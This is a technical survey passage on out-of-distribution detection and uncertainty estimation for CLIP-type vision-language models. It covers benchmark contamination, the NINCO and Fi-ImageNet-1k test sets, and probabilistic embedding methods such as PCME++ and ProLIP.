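Cleaning lowered the error on all eleven datasets that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, and the average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. It removed more than half of the measured error on Places, Textures and Species. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not check SUN, but it is a collection of scenes like Places, and Bai and colleagues found ImageNet classes in it too.

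Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with ImageNet objects and rejected all the others would have a measured FPR95 of about 57%. The published figures for MCM (44.69%) and NegLabel (35.59%) look better, but they are possible only if MCM rejects at least a quarter of the images with ImageNet objects and NegLabel at least 40%. A lower FPR95 on Places may therefore mean that a method misses ImageNet objects.

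Bitterwolf and colleagues show how a benchmark can penalise better models when its out-of-distribution images contain known classes. One photograph shows a flying fox in front of oranges, which are a known class. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counts as a success.

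This fault probably has the most effect on the highest severity levels of the benchmark by Galil and colleagues. For example, orange tree is an unlisted class in that benchmark, but any model that recognises the oranges in an image of the tree gives a high confidence. The sorting step then moves the class towards level 10. Some of CLIP's drop at that level could therefore come from correct answers, though the conventional classifiers face the same problem.

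Knowledge of these faults has spread slowly. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues still describes the four usual datasets as rigorously filtered and free of images from ImageNet's classes.

Parts of the four collections are also easy. EVA02-L misclassifies only about 1% of iNaturalist's plant images as in-distribution. A method can raise its average score a lot by doing well on plants and textures, without improving on near-OOD images.

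### NINCO: checking every image

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the faulty sets. It has 5,879 images from 64 classes, which they chose to be varied and difficult. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest from collections of food, scenes, household objects and other photographs. They excluded any class that fitted a keyword defining an ImageNet class. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet class includes the keyword "orangutan", even though the scientific name of that class refers to the Bornean species.

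They then inspected every image themselves, using a Vision Transformer's top five predictions as a reminder of which listed classes to look for. They removed images that showed any part of a listed object, images they were unsure about, and images that did not show the unlisted object, such as pictures of animal tracks. For each detector, they computed the FPR95 separately for each of the 64 classes and averaged the results.

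| Model | Score | Mean FPR95 | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-B | Highest cosine | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-B | MCM | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-L | Highest cosine | 72.5% | 79.7% |
| Zero-shot CLIP, ViT-L | MCM | 67.1% | 81.1% |
| Conventional ViT-B | Softmax confidence | 51.9% | 87.2% |
| Conventional ViT-B | Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% | 95.0% |

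The conventional model learned from ImageNet-21k's labels and then from ImageNet's, so it had far more task-specific training than CLIP. With the smaller CLIP, MCM is no better than the plain cosine on NINCO, although it was far better on the usual four collections. The theorem behind MCM assumes that an OOD image has similar cosines with all the labels. An image of a fur seal violates this assumption because it matches several sea mammal labels much better than the rest. Averaging in two classifiers trained on labelled images, as COOkeD does, helps somewhat.

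The ranking of the methods also changed. For the conventional ViT-B, ViM was the best method on the older datasets. It combines the logits with the part of an image's features that lies outside the range typical of the training images. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance was best, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. With softmax confidence as the score, fine-tuned versions of CLIP were the best models on the older datasets, but a convolutional network beat them on NINCO.

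Even the best detector, the Mahalanobis distance on the conventional ViT-B, failed on some classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as known classes, most often confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, confusing them with bagels. A similar network trained on ImageNet-21k's classes correctly identified 92% of the same fur seals. As with the wolf, the pictures contain enough information for a classifier trained on both classes to tell them apart.

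Besides near-OOD images, Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of artificial test images, including the plain black, white and grey ones that a camera fault might produce. Many detectors that did well on NINCO accepted all of the black images as in-distribution. Zero-shot CLIP did well on these tests, so it fails on different inputs than the best conventional detectors do.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k: errors found inside ImageNet

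Rozumnyi and colleagues took their OOD images from ImageNet itself. An earlier team had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Some show objects outside those classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray. These images are likely to resemble ImageNet classes because annotators once accepted them as examples of those classes.

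Two annotators examined each image, with access to a description written by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that might be confused with the object. A third annotator joined when they disagreed. The team kept 655 images, from 522 classes, for which everyone agreed on a specific name outside the list. Another 962 images showed a listed object, and 980 remained unclear.

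Rozumnyi and colleagues emphasise their result for EVA02-L. They tested it with 21 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a classifier's outputs or features without further training. With the best detector, its FPR95 was 65.0% on the new images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, another checked set, with about 32,000 images from ImageNet-21k. These figures are for a classifier trained with ImageNet's labels, so they don't describe CLIP.

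Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight CLIP-type models. The table gives their FPR95 on the same 655 images. The first column is the best of seven scores that need only the class names. The next three columns use NegLabel's score with 5,000 WordNet words as negative labels, with about 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 wrote when asked for 20 close relatives of each listed class, and with both sets. The last column uses the true names of the OOD objects, which no real user would have.

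| Model | Class names only | WordNet | GPT-5.4 relatives | Both | True names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0% | 75.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% | 21.5% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5% | 71.1% | 53.6% | 54.4% | 8.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8% | 68.9% | 51.3% | 51.2% | 6.0% |
| Average of all eight | 77.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

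Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95%, so CLIP-B/16 with class names alone is only a little better than chance. The best conventional classifier reached 64.4%, much better than CLIP-B/16 but worse than SigLIP2 with suitable negative labels. Negative labels from WordNet help little because NegLabel selects words far from the listed classes, and the OOD objects here are close to them.

The large gap between the last two columns suggests that finding the right names is the main difficulty. But Rozumnyi and colleagues kept only images whose object the annotators could name with confidence, which makes a test with the true names easier. GPT-5.4 also helped both to label the images and to list the relatives. If it tends to give the same object the same name in both tasks, its relatives would match these 522 labels better than they would match labels made without it.

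The right negative labels depend on which unfamiliar images arrive. The next table averages FPR95 over the eight models for several OOD sets.

| OOD images | WordNet | GPT-5.4 relatives | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

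Labels for close relatives of the listed classes help with the hardest images but do much worse than WordNet labels on plants and scenes, which they don't describe. Some images of listed classes probably also match the close relatives' labels, as daisies matched "african daisy", and a user must then lower the threshold to keep 95% of the listed images. Using both sets of labels is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows what kinds of images will arrive.

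With 655 images, chance alone can move an FPR95 by up to about 4 points in either direction, far less than the gap to NINCO. The choice of images is a greater limitation because they misled ImageNet's own annotators. The figures therefore reflect an extreme case, not the usual error rate on unfamiliar images.

### Test classes that CLIP met in pre-training

CLIP's pre-training data probably covered most of the OOD test classes, a problem that Li and colleagues call information leakage in their survey. They argue that it can inflate detection results, particularly for methods with negative prompts, which may recognise an OOD object from pre-training instead of inferring that it falls outside the known classes. They don't measure the effect.

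Under the label-list definition, prior exposure is not cheating, and knowing what a wolf is helps CLIP reject one. But the results may not carry over to things CLIP has never seen, such as a product released after its training data was collected, where detection could be better or worse. An unknown object might match all labels about equally badly, in which case MCM rejects it, or it might closely match a listed lookalike, with no better-matching text available. The low errors with true names in the last section rely on the encoders having learned those names, so they are weak evidence for objects whose names the text encoder doesn't know.

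There is one indirect test, for conventional classifiers. If pre-training on ImageNet-21k helps mainly by exposing a network to the test classes, the benefit should be larger for the NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these with the other NINCO classes and found no substantial difference. The same design would work for a CLIP-type model trained on public data, where one could count how often each OOD class appears in the captions and see whether detection improves with the count.

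Li and colleagues recommend testing on specialised images, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs, which CLIP has learned less about. That would be useful, but CLIP also classifies the listed categories badly on such images, so a higher detection error could come from this weakness as much as from the absence of leakage.

### When CLIP decides what counts as near

A second circularity arises when researchers use CLIP to sort the test sets by difficulty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, wanted to avoid grouping datasets by intuition. They embedded the listed and unlisted images with CLIP and measured the distance between them in four ways:

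- two measures of how much the two sets of image embeddings differ as a whole
- the angle between each unlisted image and the nearest average embedding of a listed class
- the highest cosine between each unlisted image and the listed class names

A clustering algorithm then sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far. Usefully, the groups adapt to the label list. For example, a set of house-number photos counted as mid for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet.

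In their main comparisons, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested detectors for conventional classifiers, so the CLIP model used to group the datasets was separate from the models being tested. For a CLIP-based detector, the grouping would be partly circular, because the last of the four distances, the highest cosine, is itself a detection score. A dataset whose images have high cosines with the listed names would count as near, and the cosine detector would fail on it for the same reason. The result would therefore reveal little about how well CLIP handles images that people consider similar to the known classes.

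Such choices can bias a comparison considerably. ImageNet-O, an older OOD set, contains images that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassified, and Galil and colleagues found that every other model they tested did better on it than ResNet-50. A near group selected with CLIP would likewise put CLIP at a disadvantage.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the order of the datasets stays much the same across three CLIP encoders. The exception was the distance to the class names, which they therefore never use alone. But the encoders could still share a bias. Anyone evaluating CLIP can avoid this problem by defining nearness through a biological classification or human judgement, as with NINCO's hand-picked classes.

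### Known classes in a new style

A detector can also reject images that it should accept. Suppose the class list is "dog", "wolf" and "cat", and the user has set an MCM threshold of 0.340 using ordinary photographs.

| Image | dog | wolf | cat | MCM score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.3433 | accept |
| Pencil drawing of a dog | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.3389 | reject |
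| Photograph of a fox | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.3411 | accept |

The drawing matches "a photo of a dog" less well, so all its cosines are lower and closer together. The detector rejects the drawing because of its style, even though it shows a listed animal, and accepts the unlisted fox. Lowering the threshold to admit the drawing would also admit more foxes. This probably contributes to MCM's poor results on drawings in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

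The published FPR95 understates the practical problem because researchers set a new threshold for each set of ID images, while a deployed system keeps its old one. If ID scores are normally distributed and a new image style lowers all of them by one standard deviation, the old threshold accepts 74% of ID images instead of 95%. An FPR95 computed after resetting the threshold would not show the extra rejections.

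Differences in style can also make detection look too easy. ID and OOD images from different sources may differ in camera, composition or image quality, and a detector can detect those differences instead of the unlisted class. The 2023 paper that introduced ImageNet-OOD concluded that OOD detectors respond more strongly to changes of style than to new classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues raise the same concern about NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose images were not collected through ImageNet's own process. Their own 655 images were collected that way, which may account for part of the jump from 16.9% to 65.0%. But those images were also selected for their resemblance to listed classes, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

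A sensible test for users who expect several image styles is to include them all among the in-distribution (ID) images, as the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD does, and to report how many images of listed classes the detector rejects in each style. Adding templates such as "a drawing of a" may raise the cosine similarity between drawings and their class prompts, but it can also raise the similarity for unlisted objects.

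### When conditions change over time

Image style, class frequencies and the kinds of unfamiliar object can all change after a system goes into use. With a wildlife camera, for example, snow may fall in winter, the owner may replace the lens, or a new species may move into the area. Each change affects the detector differently, and users often can't tell from its output which one has happened.

Suppose 90% of a camera's images show listed animals, and the detector accepts 95% of those images and 30% of the rest. It then accepts 88.5% of all images. Some months later it accepts only about 70%. Snow may have lowered the scores, so that the detector now accepts only 75% of the listed animals. Or the detector may work as well as before, but the share of listed animals has fallen to 62%. Either change would give an acceptance rate of about 70%. The user should lower the threshold in the first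 case, but doing so in the second would let in more unfamiliar animals.

Looking at a few dozen rejected images would usually settle the question. The user can also use these images to set a new threshold if they check some accepted images too, since most images of a new species that resembles a listed one will be accepted.

Methods that learn from incoming images, such as TINS and CoEvo, adapt to new conditions automatically. But snow could push many listed animals below the threshold at once, and the methods could then learn from these wrong rejections and make more of them. Regularly rescoring a small set of labelled photographs from each season would reveal this before many images are lost.

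## Embeddings that represent ambiguity as a distribution

All the scores so far use a single embedding for each image and each sentence. A sharp photograph of a wolf and a grey shape in a snowstorm both become unit-length vectors, which have no component for how ambiguous the image is. Some researchers therefore train encoders that return a distribution, usually a Gaussian. Its mean replaces the ordinary embedding, and its variance should grow with the ambiguity of the input.

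### Many captions fit one image

"A train" fits every photograph of a train, and a photograph of a train at a platform fits "a train", "train station" and many other texts. A point embedding has to represent each of these texts as a single point. The training data make this ambiguity harder to learn because they record only which caption came with which image. *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2021) shows four photographs of baseball players and four captions from COCO. Any of the captions would suit any of the photographs, but COCO labels only four of the sixteen combinations as matches.

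*Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (Chun, 2023) cites a count of the missing matches in COCO, where 88.2% of the images that fit a caption and 72.1% of the captions that fit an image are treated as mismatches. For example, two captions of snowboarders in mid-air may mean the same thing and have almost the same embedding, yet a given photograph is labelled as a match for only one of them. Training then pulls that embedding towards the photograph and also pushes it away, so it settles at a medium distance even though the caption describes the photograph well.

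### PCME: estimating a match by sampling

PCME (Probabilistic Cross-Modal Embedding), the method that Chun and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives each image and each caption a mean and a variance in every dimension of the shared space. It compares an image with a caption as follows:

1. Draw $J$ random points $v_1, \dots, v_J$ from the image's distribution and $J$ points $t_1, \dots, t_J$ from the caption's.
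2. Turn the distance between each of the $J^2$ pairs of points into a probability with a sigmoid.
3. Average these probabilities.

$$p(\text{match}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{j'=1}^{J} \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(a\lVert v_j - t_{j'}\rVert - b\bigr)}$$

Training adjusts $a$ and $b$ along with the encoders. The loss is $-\log p$ for a recorded match and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other image-caption pair. For a recorded match, the gradient gives most weight to the pairs of points that are already close together, so the loss hardly penalises the distant ones. A caption's distribution can therefore spread out to cover several different photographs. A further loss term keeps the variances from shrinking to zero.

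Chun and colleagues tested PCME on bird photographs with ten captions each, where images and captions of the same species are interchangeable. The table gives R-Precision, the share of correct items among the top $r$ results, where $r$ is the number of correct items in the collection.

| Training | Comparison at test time | Captions for an image | Images for a caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | Distance between points | 24.7% | 25.6% |
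| Distributions | Distance between means | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| Distributions | Sampled match probability | 26.3% | 26.8% |

Most of the gain remains when the user compares only the means, so the variances apparently help mainly by improving the means learned in training.

Chun and colleagues also sorted COCO queries into ten groups by PCME's variance. Recall@1, the share of queries whose first result is correct, fell as the variance rose. The variance grew with the share of pixels or words that they erased, though training had already included images and captions with parts missing.

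### PCME++: a distance without sampling

Sampling is expensive. With seven points per input, every comparison needs 49 distances, which rules out ordinary fast search over large collections. Chun's 2023 method, PCME++, replaces the samples with the expected squared distance between a random point from one distribution and a random point from the other. Two facts about Gaussians give it in closed form:

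1. The difference between two independent Gaussian points is itself Gaussian. Its mean is $\mu_v - \mu_t$, and its variance in each dimension is $\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2$.
2. The expected squared length of a Gaussian vector is the squared length of its mean plus the sum of its variances.

Together, these give

$$d(v,t) = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \sum_{k}\bigl(\sigma_{v,k}^2 + \sigma_{t,k}^2\bigr)$$

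The match probability is a sigmoid of $-a\,d + b$. A two-dimensional example shows how variance can account for ambiguity. Let $a = 10$ and $b = 5$, and suppose a photograph has its mean at (1, 0). If a certain kind of caption is labeled a match for this photograph only half of the time, the loss is lowest when the match probability is 50%, which requires $d = 0.5$.

| Caption | Its mean | Squared distance between means | Sum of all variances | $d$ | Match probability |
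| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear match | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Ambiguous, as a point | (0.75, 0.66) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Ambiguous, as a distribution | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.02 | 2.02 | under 0.1% |

A point embedding can reach 50% only by moving 41 degrees away from the photograph, which may bring it close to pictures of something else. A distribution can widen instead, without moving its mean. The added variance increases its distance from every image by the same amount, so it doesn't get closer to any of them.

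The Wasserstein distance, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, doesn't have this effect. Its second term, $\lVert \sigma_v - \sigma_t \rVert^2$, is zero whenever the two spreads are equal, whatever their size. Chun compared the two distances on 1,500 artificial points in two dimensions, 450 of which could belong to either of two classes. With the new distance, the average variance was 3.05 for the ambiguous points and 1.68 for the others, compared with 2.80 and 2.69 with the Wasserstein distance.

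If another caption lies closer to an image than the recorded one, PCME++ also treats it as a probable match, with a small weight. Chun fine-tuned CLIP models on COCO with several losses and tested them on image and caption search. The mAP@R column, where 100 is perfect, uses a version of the test set to which earlier researchers had added missing matches. VSE∞ trains each pair against its most confusing mismatch.

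| Encoder | Training on COCO | mAP@R | Recall@1, original COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's loss | 39.0 | 53.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | VSE∞ | 40.0 | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | PCME | 39.1 | 53.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | PCME++ | 40.1 | 55.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP's loss | 35.6 | 45.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | VSE∞ | 20.2 | 22.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | PCME | 41.2 | 61.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | PCME++ | 42.1 | 64.3% |

With the smaller encoder, PCME++ is no better than the best point method, but with the larger one it is far ahead. Chun presumes this is because a large point model has enough capacity to fit the false mismatches. Unsuitable training settings may also explain part of the gap. All methods used settings chosen for VSE∞ with the small encoder, and VSE∞ with the large encoder did worse than the same CLIP without training on COCO (mAP@R of 28.0).

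PCME++ did not improve zero-shot classification when Chun trained two ViT-B/16 models on the same modest collection of web images. With 80 prompt templates, the model trained with CLIP's loss reached 35.5% accuracy on ImageNet and PCME++ reached 34.2%. Keeping only the least uncertain templates raised PCME++ to 41.8%, but Chun used the ImageNet test images to choose how many to keep for each class.

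### ProLIP: an uncertainty token and a rule about inclusion

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to CLIP's scale in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training*, training their model, ProLIP, on more than a billion image-text pairs. Each encoder is a Transformer with one extra input, the uncertainty token, whose output gives the logarithm of the variance in each of 768 dimensions. The token adds 0.3 million parameters to a 150-million-parameter model, while the separate block that PCME++ uses adds about 20 million.

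ProLIP's means have length one, so $\lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu_v \cdot \mu_t$. Substituting this into the PCME++ distance and taking $1 - d/2$ gives a cosine similarity with a penalty for uncertainty:

$$s(v,t) = \mu_v \cdot \mu_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl(\sigma_{v,k}^2 + \sigma_{t,k}^2\bigr)$$

This score goes into SigLIP's sigmoid loss in place of the cosine. By itself, the loss often produced variances that made no sense to people. A text as general as "photo" should cover all photographs, but sometimes it had a small variance. Chun and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares two distributions with densities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

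$$\mathcal{H}(Z_1 \subset Z_2) = \log \int p_1(x)^2\, p_2(x)\,dx - \log \int p_1(x)\, p_2(x)^2\,dx$$

A positive value should mean that $Z_2$ includes $Z_1$. In one dimension, if $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the value is 0.49, and swapping them gives −0.49. The loss pushes each caption to include its image, and an input with 75% of its parts hidden to include the complete input.

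The formula is a weaker test of inclusion than its name suggests. Swapping the two distributions only flips the sign of the result, so it cannot be negative in both directions, although Chun and colleagues write that it is when neither distribution includes the other. If the centres in the example are ten units apart, the value rises to 6.05, even though the narrow distribution then lies far outside the wide one. The loss therefore mainly controls which distribution is wider, and the matching loss has to bring the centres together.

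The table compares ViT-B/16 models that saw the same 1.28 billion training examples.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average of 38 tasks | Retrieval (3 of the tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 67.2% | 57.1% | 53.4% |
| SigLIP | 67.4% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| ProLIP | 67.8% | 57.9% | 53.0% |

After training on ten times as many examples, ProLIP reached 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for a CLIP model trained equally long. Learning distributions evidently doesn't reduce accuracy, but these differences of about a point are too small to justify switching.

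The text variances also help little in choosing templates. Dropping the most uncertain of 80 templates raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Chun and colleagues raised it by one point, to 75.6%, by fitting the weight of each template to five labelled images per class. For the black-footed ferret, a template with the word "my" received more than half the weight, because many of the pictures show pets.

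### Does the variance rise when information is missing?

For text, ProLIP's variance mostly behaves as intended. Short captions tend to have larger variances than long ones, and among three million web captions the most uncertain was "film series". Chun and colleagues also used sequences of captions that become more specific, such as "water sports", "kite surfing" and then longer descriptions of the same scene. In 90% of the steps, the more general caption had the larger variance. Length isn't the only influence, since some long strings of advertising keywords also had very large variances.

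Images give a much weaker signal. Chun and colleagues covered the centre of ImageNet photographs and, in a separate test on 1,000 images, altered the pixels to mislead the model.

| Change to the images | Accuracy | Average image uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.6% | 0.0148 |
| Centre covered, 5% of the image | 73.8% | 0.0152 |
| Centre covered, 10% of the image | 73.2% | 0.0153 |
| None (1,000 images) | 72.9% | 0.0147 |
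| Attack, 1 step | 20.0% | 0.0149 |
| Attack, 10 steps | 2.6% | 0.0175 |
| Attack, 40 steps | 2.5% | 0.0190 |

The uncertainty rises, as it should, but only by about 1% after a single attack step that removes most of the accuracy. A third test compared full COCO photographs with cut-outs of the largest object in each, pasted on a blank background. The average uncertainty was 0.015 for the cut-outs and 0.014 for the full photographs.

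The loss partly determines whether images or texts are more uncertain. In a small training run without the inclusion terms, images had an average variance of 0.33 and texts 0.07. Adding the rule that captions include their images reversed the order, to 0.008 for images and 0.23 for texts. The finding that texts are more uncertain than images therefore reflects the developers' choice of loss and does not independently confirm that choice.

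In ProLIP, an image's variance reflects how widely its possible captions vary, rather than how hard the image is to classify. A single object on a white background gets a high variance because its web caption could be a product name, a description or the title printed on a book, while a busy scene that calls for a specific caption gets a low one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation between image uncertainty and accuracy was −0.98, as one would hope. On ImageNet it was +0.98, so ProLIP most often misclassified the images with the lowest uncertainty. Chun and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour for a model of captions, and they leave converting the variance into a classification uncertainty to future work.

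### Ambiguity of the input and ignorance of the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input. For example, the text "a pet" fits both a cat and a dog, and no amount of training would settle which one the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training data. A model that has seen no sketches may be unsure about a sketch of a cat that any person would recognise, and more training data would help. PCME, PCME++ and ProLIP estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

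These three methods train the encoders. Many users already have a CLIP model and want to keep its embeddings and predictions, so other methods add the uncertainty afterwards. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods and proposes a new one.

ProbVLM (2023), by Uddeshya Upadhyay and colleagues, trains a small network on top of the frozen encoders to predict a bell-shaped distribution around each embedding. This distribution gives the aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate the epistemic uncertainty, ProbVLM runs the network several times, switching off random units each time, and measures how much the results vary.

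BayesVLM (2024), by Anton Baumann and colleagues, works on the final linear layers that map both encoders' features into the shared space. It uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the trained weights by a Gaussian centred on them. The Gaussian is narrow where a small change in the weights would raise the training loss sharply, and wide where it would hardly matter. If $f$ is the feature vector that enters the layer, and $w$ the weights that produce one entry of the embedding, with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, that entry has

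$$\text{mean } \hat{w} \cdot f, \qquad \text{variance } f^{\top} \Sigma f$$

The variance is large when the features point in a direction that the training data constrained only weakly, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires the training loss and its second derivatives, whereas ProbVLM needs only the embeddings.

GeoFlowVLM estimates the density of image and text embeddings in their shared space, using a generative model trained on a million captioned web images. Its aleatoric score for a text uses the ratio that CLIP's training approximates, which is how much more often an image and a text occur together than by chance. The score is the negative average logarithm of this ratio over the images that fit the text. If a text fits all its matching images equally well, the score is −6.9 when it fits one image in 1,000, −2.3 when it fits one in ten, and 0, the maximum,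 when it fits every image.

Nautiyal and colleagues' epistemic score is the negative logarithm of the joint density of the image and the label CLIP chose for it. The score is high if the image is unusual or if such an image rarely appears with such a text. An image counts as unusual if it is unlike the million web images, which stand in for CLIP's unavailable training data.

The GeoFlowVLM paper tested the aleatoric score on search by sorting queries into ten groups and checking whether Recall@1 fell from the most certain group to the least certain. A rank correlation of −1 means that it fell at every step. GeoFlowVLM's correlation was negative in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and search direction, and ProbVLM's in 14. GeoFlowVLM was strongest where many images are correct answers. When CLIP searched for flower images from a caption, GeoFlowVLM's correlation was −0.98, compared with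 −0.82 for ProbVLM and +0.66 for one version of AsymVLM, a method that spreads each embedding over the surface of the sphere. On everyday photographs with a single recorded match, ProbVLM and AsymVLM did better in most cases. *FUSE* (2026) also turns frozen embeddings into distributions and combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one estimate.

### A small variance does not make the label right

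With only "dog" and "cat" on the list, a sharp photograph of a wolf may have a tiny variance, yet its mean is still closer to "dog" than to "cat". ProLIP's formula makes the limitation exact. The difference between the scores of two labels is

$$s(v,\text{dog}) - s(v,\text{cat}) = \mu_v \cdot (\mu_{\text{dog}} - \mu_{\text{cat}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k\bigl(\sigma_{\text{dog},k}^2 - \sigma_{\text{cat},k}^2\bigr)$$

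The image's variance cancels out when labels are compared, so it cannot change which label scores highest or the softmax confidences over the labels. It lowers sigmoid scores, but by the same number of logits for every label. A user has to look at the variance separately to benefit from it.

Epistemic scores should do better at flagging wrong labels. Nautiyal and colleagues ranked 10,000 ImageNet images by such scores and measured accuracy on the tenth that each method rated most certain. With a CLIP ViT-H/14, accuracy on that tenth was 83.9% for GeoFlowVLM and 81.2% for ProbVLM. With a SigLIP model, ProbVLM did better, at 83.5% against 81.0%. These results are modest, because in tests by Miller and colleagues a much smaller CLIP was right 95% of the time on about a fifth of ImageNet images, selected by ordinary softmax confidence.

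*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) compares probabilistic embeddings directly with softmax. It tests how well each score separates a CLIP-type model's correct answers from its mistakes when the true label is among the candidate labels. The table shows results for the ViT-B/32 models. FPR95 is the share of mistakes that a threshold accepts when it keeps 95% of the correct answers.

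| Score | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 80.7% | 71.4% | 63.3% |
| BayesVLM | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.5% |
| PCME++ | 77.3% | 71.8% | 89.3% |
| ProbVLM | 50.2% | 95.3% | 42.7% |
| One Gaussian per class, with softmax | 87.5% | 55.3% | 96.4% |

On ImageNet, none of the three earlier probabilistic methods has a higher AUROC than plain softmax, and ProbVLM is at chance. PCME++ looks much better on satellite images, but its other scores there imply that it classified nearly all the images correctly. It had presumably been trained on that task, whereas the softmax baseline had not.

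ProLIP with a ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 70.6% on ImageNet, probably about ten points worse than CLIP-B/16. CLIP-B/16 had 81.3% with a fitted temperature, which hardly changed the ranking in Lin and colleagues' other tests. Its softmax figure without the fitted temperature is uncertain because they print the same softmax results for CLIP-B/16 and SigLIP on three datasets, evidently by mistake.

Tests on images of unlisted classes are scarcer. Nautiyal and colleagues checked whether the image part of their epistemic score separates their web images from images in the classification datasets. This part of the score did about as well as REPVLM, a method that models images and texts separately, and better than ProbVLM. But the test defines OOD by the image's source rather than by the label list, so it does not show whether the score would reject the wolf.

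The last row of Lin and colleagues' comparison uses distributions in a different way. Their method describes the spread of each class, not the ambiguity of each input:

1. Embed labelled images of every class with the frozen image encoder.
2. Compress the embeddings to 128 dimensions, because a covariance matrix for the full embedding is unstable.
3. Fit one Gaussian to each class.
4. For a new image, compute its density under every class's Gaussian and turn these densities into probabilities with a softmax.
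5. Average the probability of CLIP's chosen label with CLIP's own softmax confidence.

An image that CLIP calls a husky but lies far from the other husky photographs gets a low score, even if it is sharp. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) also models each class as a Gaussian. The method by Lin and colleagues beat the other scores in their tests with as few as ten labelled images per class, but it depends on new images resembling those examples. With Gaussians fitted to ordinary ImageNet photographs, its AUROC on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A was 68.8%, against 76.1% for softmax confidence alone.

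## What these signals add to multimodal language models built on CLIP

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in free text. Many such models contain CLIP's image encoder, but CLIP's confidence scores and its warning signs for unfamiliar images don't carry over to them. Both come from comparing images with texts, and these models leave out the parts of CLIP that make the comparison.

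### What LLaVA takes from CLIP

LLaVA is an open model that many researchers use for experiments. Version 1.5 answers a question about a picture in three steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder, a ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into a grid of 24 × 24 patches and computes a feature vector for each of the 576 patches.
2. A projector, which is a small trained network, maps each vector into the space of the language model's word embeddings.
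3. The language model processes the projected vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and generates the answer word by word.

LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, logit scale or softmax, and it takes the patch features from before the final layer that maps them into the shared image-text space. Fitting a temperature to CLIP therefore doesn't change LLaVA's answers. LLaVA also has no label list, so it doesn't compute an OOD score such as MCM.

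The language model does assign each word a probability of coming next, but this differs from the probability that the word describes the image correctly. If LLaVA has written "This is a" and gives "dog" 70%, the other 30% may be on "puppy", "golden" or "photo", and the animal may be a dog in all of these cases.

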